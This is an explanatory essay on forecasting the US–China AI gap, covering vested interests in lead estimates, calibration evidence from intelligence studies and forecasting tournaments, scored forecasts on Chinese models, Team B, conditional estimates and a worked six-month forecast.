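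A company can benefit from describing its lead over rivals as large to customers and small to officials. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it presented the model as a leap in ability and also called on the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead". Both statements may be true, since a company can have a real lead and still fear losing it.

Chip companies and AI developers can have different interests. Nvidia has called the export controls "misguided" and would sell more chips without them. It gains if Chinese companies seem able to manage without American chips, because that makes the controls look pointless. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for tighter controls, which would slow some of his competitors.

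### Opposite lessons from Kimi K3

On 17 July, the day after K3's release, Sacks blamed American policy for helping China catch up. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that he criticised bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed giving the government the power to block models that fail independent safety tests.

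In an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations about two weeks later, McGuire concluded instead that the United States should stop Chinese companies from using American chips anywhere in the world. He argued that the larger lead would give the country time to regulate its own AI companies safely. At about the same time, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the government not to rush into restricting open-weight models, arguing that doing so would let China dominate the field.

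Sacks and McGuire gave similar estimates of the American lead. In June Sacks had put it at six to nine months, and McGuire's estimate was six to eight. They disagreed about what would make the lead grow, so a better measurement of K3 would not have settled their dispute.

They also had to judge how China had come so close. McGuire relied partly on a White House statement that Moonshot had trained K3 using banned American chips in Thailand and data from American models. Chan thought the gap was too small for distillation alone to explain, and gave more weight to Chinese talent and investment. If officials had secret evidence about the chips, some of this disagreement came from secrecy. But people could accept the White House's account of the chips and still sincerely disagree about how much distillation had helped.

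### Whether a motive makes an estimate wrong

People's interests affect how much one should learn from what they say, but do not show that their estimates are wrong. A company that would profit from fear of China may still be right that China is close.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that China is less than six months behind. A lobbyist who benefits from a small gap would claim it is under six months 90% of the time if that is true, and 60% of the time if it is false. Hearing this claim should raise the observer's estimate only to 50%. If the lobbyist would make the claim whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 40% rather than fall.

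Suppose someone who benefits from a large gap says it is small. Such a person might say this 50% of the time if the gap is small and only 5% of the time if it is not. The observer should then raise the estimate to about 87%. This is why an admission like Tang's can be stronger evidence than many confident statements from American companies.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with private information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. They say some people probably believe their own claims about China, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. Transformer makes the same point, but the two sources are less independent than they seem because both draw heavily on the work of the same researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Transformer also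 declares an interest, since its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

Both critiques are mainly about what China is trying to do. Transformer points out that the Chinese government's main AI plan does not mention AGI, and that the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. This is good evidence that China is not running a Manhattan Project for AI, but weak evidence about how good Chinese models are, because private companies can build excellent models without such a project.

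Ignoring everyone with a vested interest would also mean ignoring the people who know most. Only Anthropic can see all the requests that Chinese companies send to Claude, and only the American laboratories know when their own models were ready. McGuire observed that the people who know most about unreleased models seem to be the most worried, which is some reason to take the models seriously. But many of them chose their work because they already expected AI to become very powerful, and they worry mostly about AI itself, so their worry is weak evidence of how far behind China is.

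Insiders can sometimes withhold what they know and still prove later that they knew it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it withheld descriptions of most of the software flaws the model had found, because criminals might have used them. For many of these flaws, it published a *cryptographic hash* of the description, a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it matches the code and was therefore written by April.

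A laboratory could publish the hash of a private estimate of a rival's progress and reveal the estimate a year later. This would work only if the laboratory promised to reveal every estimate, because otherwise it could publish the hashes of ten estimates and later reveal only the most accurate one.

Outside testing can verify more than a hash can. Anthropic let government organisations and other outside groups test Mythos Preview before the announcement. These testers had less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate the model's abilities, but the public still had to rely on what the testers and Anthropic chose to publish.

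## Which methods improve calibration

The best evidence on calibration comes from studies that score every forecast in a set, which largely avoids the selection problem. Researchers have done this for Canadian intelligence reports and for a series of American forecasting tournaments. Only a few scored questions concern Chinese AI.

### Canadian intelligence forecasts

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied reports that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote on the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In the internal versions, the analysts gave most forecasts a probability out of ten, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely". Two experts from outside the analysts' division then checked what had happened.

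Of the 1,514 forecasts in the study, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, which breaks down as follows:

0.240 (unpredictability) + 0.016 (calibration error) − 0.182 (resolution) = 0.074

Forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts' probabilities were typically off by about 13 percentage points, mainly because the analysts were too cautious. They were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious because they have to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and readers.

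A consistent bias like this is easy to correct. Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability f with a more extreme one:

f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

With a = 2.2, the correction changes a forecast of 75% to 92%. It reduced the typical error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2, but this test favors the correction because the value 2.2 was chosen to fit the same forecasts. The correction would also make an overconfident group's forecasts worse. The NATO and partner officials' 90% judgments were true only 57% of the time, and the correction would raise each of those judgments to 99%.

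The study left out 16% of the analysts' unconditional forecasts because they used words such as "could", which were too vague to convert into a probability. About a fifth of the forecasts with a numeric probability had no clear outcome. Treating the vaguely worded forecasts as 50% raises the Brier score only to 0.097, so leaving them out doesn't explain the good result. Easy topics don't seem to explain it either, since *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up with 3,622 forecasts, found that the reports' most important judgments were as accurate as the rest. But neither study focused on foreign technology, where an analyst may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right.

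### The American forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, paid five university groups to compete at forecasting world events. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the questions included the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea. Each group could use any method, and the lowest Brier score won.

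The Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament, ran experiments during it. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years and 199 questions. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to receive training or not. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the project put the best 2% of forecasters together in elite teams.

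The table shows average scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The figures are half the published ones, because the tournament used Brier's original scale.

| Forecasters | First week | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| In teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Elite teams | 0.13 | 0.04 |

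Working in a team helped more than training did. This comparison may understate the gain from training, because some of the "untrained" people had taken a different course the year before. The elite teams were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last.

Random assignment makes it fairly certain that training and teamwork caused the improvements. The elite teams' success is harder to explain, because their members were already the best forecasters and no comparable group of top forecasters worked alone. Calibration was good overall. Forecasters were overconfident by about 3 percentage points, and training and teamwork together reduced this to 1 point.

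Averaging forecasts also helps. If one person says 60% and another says 80%, and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. The squared error of their average forecast, 70%, is 0.09. The squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors, although the best forecaster may still do better.

A simple average of forecasts is often too cautious. Suppose ten people each know a different piece of evidence for an event, and each says 70%. Someone who knew all ten pieces would be more confident than that. The Good Judgment Project therefore moved its combined forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project beat the simple average of the crowd through training, elite teams and better ways of combining forecasts. Similar corrections work for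 AI forecasting systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites one case where adjusting probabilities to fit the system's past record improved its Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934.

The tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. Its methods may work less well for forecasting a rival's technology five years ahead, because forecasters get little feedback over that time and many of their assumptions can change.

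### Scored forecasts on Chinese AI

Forecasting websites have asked a few questions about Chinese AI that have clear answers:

| Question | Date of forecast | Chance given | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "frontier" Chinese model before 2027 | January–February 2024 | 81% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A Chinese model in Arena's top three within a year | January 2025 | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| A Chinese model equals one of o3's main scores by early February 2025 | January 2025 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
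| A Chinese model above all of OpenAI's on Arena at the end of March 2025 | March 2025 | 26% | No | 0.07 |
| A company outside five named American ones leads Arena in November 2025 | April 2025 | 11% | No | 0.01 |

The second question is the best test of what forecasters expected before DeepSeek's R1. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) opened it in October 2024, and 88 people took part. Around 23 November, three days after DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model, the crowd put the probability at only 24%, 3 points lower than at the end of October. One forecaster had given 4%. The question closed on 23 January, three days after R1's release, because R1 had reached third place. The crowd was still at 30%. The 88 forecasters had made only 231 forecasts in three and a half months, so many probably reacted too slowly.

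The third question, *Will a Chinese AI developer announce a model rivaling o3 performance*, comes from a betting market with 15 traders. R1 was close to o1 but well short of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. On the AIME mathematics competition, for example, R1 scored 79.8% and o3 scored 96.7%. Forecasters can therefore be too sceptical about a rival on one question and roughly right on another, a few weeks apart.

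The accurate forecast on Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027* (2024) is weak evidence of foresight, because the answer came only five weeks after the question opened. On Epoch AI's scale, no Chinese model passed even the original GPT-4 until three months later, so the question must have used a loose definition of "frontier". The other two forecasts, from Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all OpenAI* (2025) and Good Judgment Open (2024), were right that a Chinese lead was unlikely in the near future.

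The five probabilities add up to about 1.7, so well-calibrated forecasters would expect one or two of the events to happen, and two did. The average squared error is 0.13, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But five questions are far too few to judge calibration, and a different fifth question could have changed the average a lot.

It is also unclear whether the forecasters did better than simply extrapolating the trend. Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones on average, and never less than four. A model four months behind would usually rank below several newer American models, so the trend would also have suggested a low chance of R1 reaching Arena's top three. Extrapolation was more accurate than many experts for Kimi K3, whose early score was on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Those experts had not expected such a model for another six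 months.

Shortly before K3's release, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that monitors large-scale risks, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach 160 points on Epoch AI's index by March 2027. Their forecast was close to the trend, but it has not yet been resolved.

Annual prediction lists are harder to score because most give no probabilities. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, predicted in October 2024 that an open-source model would surpass o1 on a range of reasoning tests. R1 did so on several, by less than one percentage point each. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. That 48% hit rate could be excellent or poor, depending on how bold the predictions were.

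Expert surveys have often left out questions about rivals' AI progress. AI Digest, an educational website, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025 but did not ask about China.

### Numbers instead of words

In 1951 the American agencies wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, had meant odds of about 65%. He asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In 1964 he proposed fixed meanings for such words, with "probable" standing for about 75% rather than the 60 or 65% that Smith described.

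Vague words can also hide bad news. Before the American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, military planners put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". He took this to mean that the odds were good.

Numbers make errors visible, but there is less evidence that writing them down improves judgment by itself. The Canadian follow-up study translated words such as "likely" into numbers and found that those forecasts were also well calibrated. Words with agreed meanings may therefore be good enough for a careful organisation, although the researchers could translate only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts.

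### A trend as the starting point

A forecaster who starts from a trend has to explain any departure from it. In the AI Digest survey, the typical forecast was close to the result on most benchmarks. The largest miss was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where forecasters expected a top score of 62% and the best model reached 82%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* partly attributes this miss to forecasters arguing that the test was hard instead of extending its past scores.

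The same survey also shows how forecasts based on trends can fail. Forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure. The more optimistic forecasters expected revenue to triple, but even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

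A trend is most reliable while its causes stay the same. In July, Sentinel's forecasters thought Chinese models would reach the American level if existing trends continued, but they saw a chip shortage as the most likely reason for those trends to change. Naming a cause in this way is a good way to depart from a trend because others can check it.

### Tests chosen in advance

The State of AI Report also had trouble grading its own forecast about China. In 2025 it predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake American labs on a major leaderboard. Its article *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead* said that the result should cover broad ability and that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". But in October 2026 the report counted the prediction as correct because Kimi K3 had come first on Arena's leaderboard for building websites.

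They openly described K3's win as a lead on one task only, but the change still turned what would have been a miss into a hit. If they had specified the leaderboard and required rank in the prediction, they could not have chosen between the two readings after seeing the result.

Developers can train for public tests, and outsiders can't check secret ones. A sensible compromise is to choose one public index and one held-out test at the start and report both results, even if they disagree.

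### Reading the rival's own words

No experiment has measured how much forecasters gain from reading a rival's papers in the original language. The case for doing so rests on examples such as DeepSeek. Language was only part of the problem there, because most forecasters also overlooked the company's papers in English. Translation software has also lowered the language barrier, so analysts now mainly need enough technical knowledge to tell which of thousands of papers matter.

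Speaking the language also lets an analyst ask questions. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* describes how its writer long wondered what it meant to say that Chinese research was a few months behind, and got a clear explanation only after a week of talking with people who worked in the industry in China.

### Separate figures for "has", "could" and "will"

Readers of the 1957 and 1958 missile estimates mistook what the Soviets could build for what they would build. This mistake is harder to make when an estimate gives three separate probabilities. For example, an analyst might give a 5% chance that a rival already has a model of a given level, a 60% chance that it could build one within a year, and a 45% chance that it will release one.

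The probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. A rival can't release a model it can't build, so the probability that it will release one should never be higher than the probability that it could. Checking this takes almost no effort and catches some careless estimates.

The main weakness, besides the difficulty of scoring "could", is that splitting a question creates more chances for error. If an analyst splits a forecast into five necessary steps and gives each one 80% when the true figure is 90%, the combined forecast will be 33% instead of 59%.

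### Publishing past forecasts

In the tournaments, forecasters could see their own Brier scores and those of their group's leaders. Everyone had this feedback, so the experiments did not show how much it helped. Mandel and Barnes argue that analysts need such feedback because they are unlikely to notice a habit such as underconfidence by reviewing one case at a time.

Publishing only forecasters' errors can mislead people. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI*, a post on a forum popular with AI researchers, lists failed predictions about Chinese AI and calls for holding the forecasters to account. The list is useful, but it omits the predictions that came true, so readers can't tell how often forecasters were right. It may also encourage the "accountability ping-pong" that Tetlock and Mellers described. A record of all correct and incorrect predictions avoids both problems.

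### Team B

Another common proposal is to give a second team the same evidence and ask it to challenge the first. The best-known case is from 1976, when George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts compete with the agencies' analysts. One panel studied Soviet air defences, another studied missile accuracy, and a third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic aims. "Team B" usually refers to the third panel.

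Team B had access to the secret evidence the agencies were using for that year's estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Its organisers deliberately chose members who were more pessimistic about the Soviet threat than the agencies were. The team concluded that the agencies had counted weapons carefully but misunderstood their purpose. It accused the agencies of mirror-imaging, which meant assuming that Soviet leaders, like Americans, mainly wanted to deter an attack. The team believed the Soviets wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

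Some of the team's more specific claims were badly wrong. It expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235. It also treated a lack of evidence as support for a larger threat, as analysts had with the missile gap. It found no sign that the Soviets had a new way to detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have secretly put one into service. No such system has come to light.

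Team B's defenders say it was right about mirror-imaging and Soviet military thinking. They have a point, since Soviet officers did plan in detail for fighting a nuclear war, and the agencies had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s. But such planning doesn't show that Soviet leaders expected to win a nuclear war or wanted to start one. The team's claim about Soviet aims was also too broad to score, unlike its forecast of 500 bombers.

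The exercise is a poor test of rival teams in general because its organisers chose a team that leaned towards expecting a stronger rival. Such a team can correct an estimate that is too low but will worsen one that is too high. A fairer design would add a team that expects a weaker rival, or assign analysts to teams at random. Each team would write down probabilities before seeing the others' work, so that someone could score them later.

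*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that intelligence agencies have adopted many techniques because respected insiders recommended them, without testing whether they work. The same caution applies to using rival teams, since the tournament results support a different method, in which team members share information.

### Conditional estimates

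Governments often need to know what would happen if they changed something, such as how far behind a rival would be if the leader paused its work or stopped the rival from distilling its models. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any American government project to build very powerful AI should have a special office to track rivals and procedures for pausing in an emergency. The people deciding whether to pause would need this kind of estimate.

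Extending the current trend isn't enough, because the change may affect the causes of the trend. In the earlier example of distillation, the leader gained one point a month, and the rival half a point plus a tenth of the gap. If the gap starts at five points, it changes as follows over six months:

| | Distillation continues | Distillation stops |
|---|---|---|
| Leader continues | 5 points | 8 points |
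| Leader pauses | 0.3 points | 2 points |

Before the change, the rival was gaining one point a month. An analyst who extended that trend would expect the rival to be a point ahead after a six-month pause. In this example, the rival never gets ahead during the pause, because it has less to copy as it gets closer.

How much blocking distillation would slow a rival depends on how the rival has kept up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in a year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Blocking distillation could slow those two companies a great deal if they stay close mainly by copying, but it will do little if they stay close mainly by using their chips more efficiently.

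Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. If a forecaster predicts a ten-month lag after a pause and the leader never pauses, the forecast can't be scored. Of the 3,881 judgments in the Canadian reports, 15% were conditional, and Mandel and Barnes left them all out. Even when the condition comes true, the result can mislead, because a leader may be more willing to pause when its rivals are far behind. Long lags after pauses therefore wouldn't show that pausing is harmless.

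A government can learn more by forecasting the outcome of each option before it decides. For example, it could forecast how far behind the rival will be in six months if new safeguards against distillation begin in January, and how far behind if they don't. It can later score the forecast for the option it chose. The tournaments included some questions of this kind.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster had asked on 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3's release, "Will a Chinese model match today's public frontier within six months?"

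The forecaster first has to define the terms. The best public model on Epoch AI's index was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The answer is yes if a Chinese company releases a model by 17 January 2027 with an estimated score at least as high as Fable 5's on the same version of the index. Scores published up to a month later count, to allow time for testing. A separate question is whether the model also equals Fable 5 on a named held-out test.

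The starting rate comes from earlier American models that led the field when they came out:

| American model | Release | First Chinese match | Within six months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024 | No |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | January 2025 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | July 2025 | Yes |
| o3 | April 2025 | After December 2025 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About April 2026 | No |

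Two out of five cases is a rate of 40%. The dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 come from Epoch AI's scores. The o3 case was close, since the best Chinese model of 2025 scored 145.3 and o3 scored 146.8, a difference well within the margin of error. With only five cases, changing one would move the rate by 20 percentage points, so the forecaster should look for other evidence.

Extrapolating from a trend gives a similar estimate. In July, scaling01 put K3 about 4.5 points behind Fable 5, and his central forecast for all Chinese models implied progress of about 0.7 points a month. At that rate, a Chinese model would match Fable 5 in late January, slightly after the deadline, which suggests that the chance of one doing so in time is a little below 50%.

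Sentinel's forecast is more optimistic. It gave 73% for a score of 160, about the level of Fable 5 on scaling01's estimate, by March 2027, roughly eight months away. If the chance were the same each month, the figure for six months would be:

1 − 0.27^(6/8) ≈ 63%

This is probably too high, because a rival that still has to close a gap is less likely to succeed in the first months than in later ones. The forecaster might therefore settle on 45%.

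The forecaster then adjusts for facts that the starting figure doesn't already include. Moonshot usually released a major model every six months, so its next one could easily miss the deadline by a few days, but several other Chinese companies might release a strong model first. If these roughly cancel out, the forecast stays at 45%. The forecaster should not lower it for the chip shortage in general, because Chinese companies were already short of chips when they set the trend.

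The reports of 26 November about delays and tighter chip rules were new information. Suppose no Chinese model had qualified by then, and the forecaster thought such reports were three times as likely if no model was going to qualify as they were if one was. The odds of a model qualifying would fall from 45:55 to 15:55, and the forecast would fall from 45% to about 21%.

The tournament averaged each forecaster's score over all the days a question was open, and the same rule works here. The forecast would stand at 45% for 132 days and at 21% for 52. The table compares it with a forecaster who stayed at the starting rate of 40% throughout:

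| Outcome | Adjusted forecast | Starting rate only |
|---|---|---|
| No Chinese match | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| Chinese match | 0.393 | 0.360 |

The extra work will have improved the score by only 0.002 if no Chinese model qualifies, and worsened it if one does. Either result would be weak evidence about the method, so the forecaster should keep both sets of scores over many questions. A new six-month question every January and July would give only 20 results in ten years. With added questions about other rivals and particular skills, such as mathematics or cybersecurity, the forecaster would learn sooner whether the method helps, although the results would be partly related.
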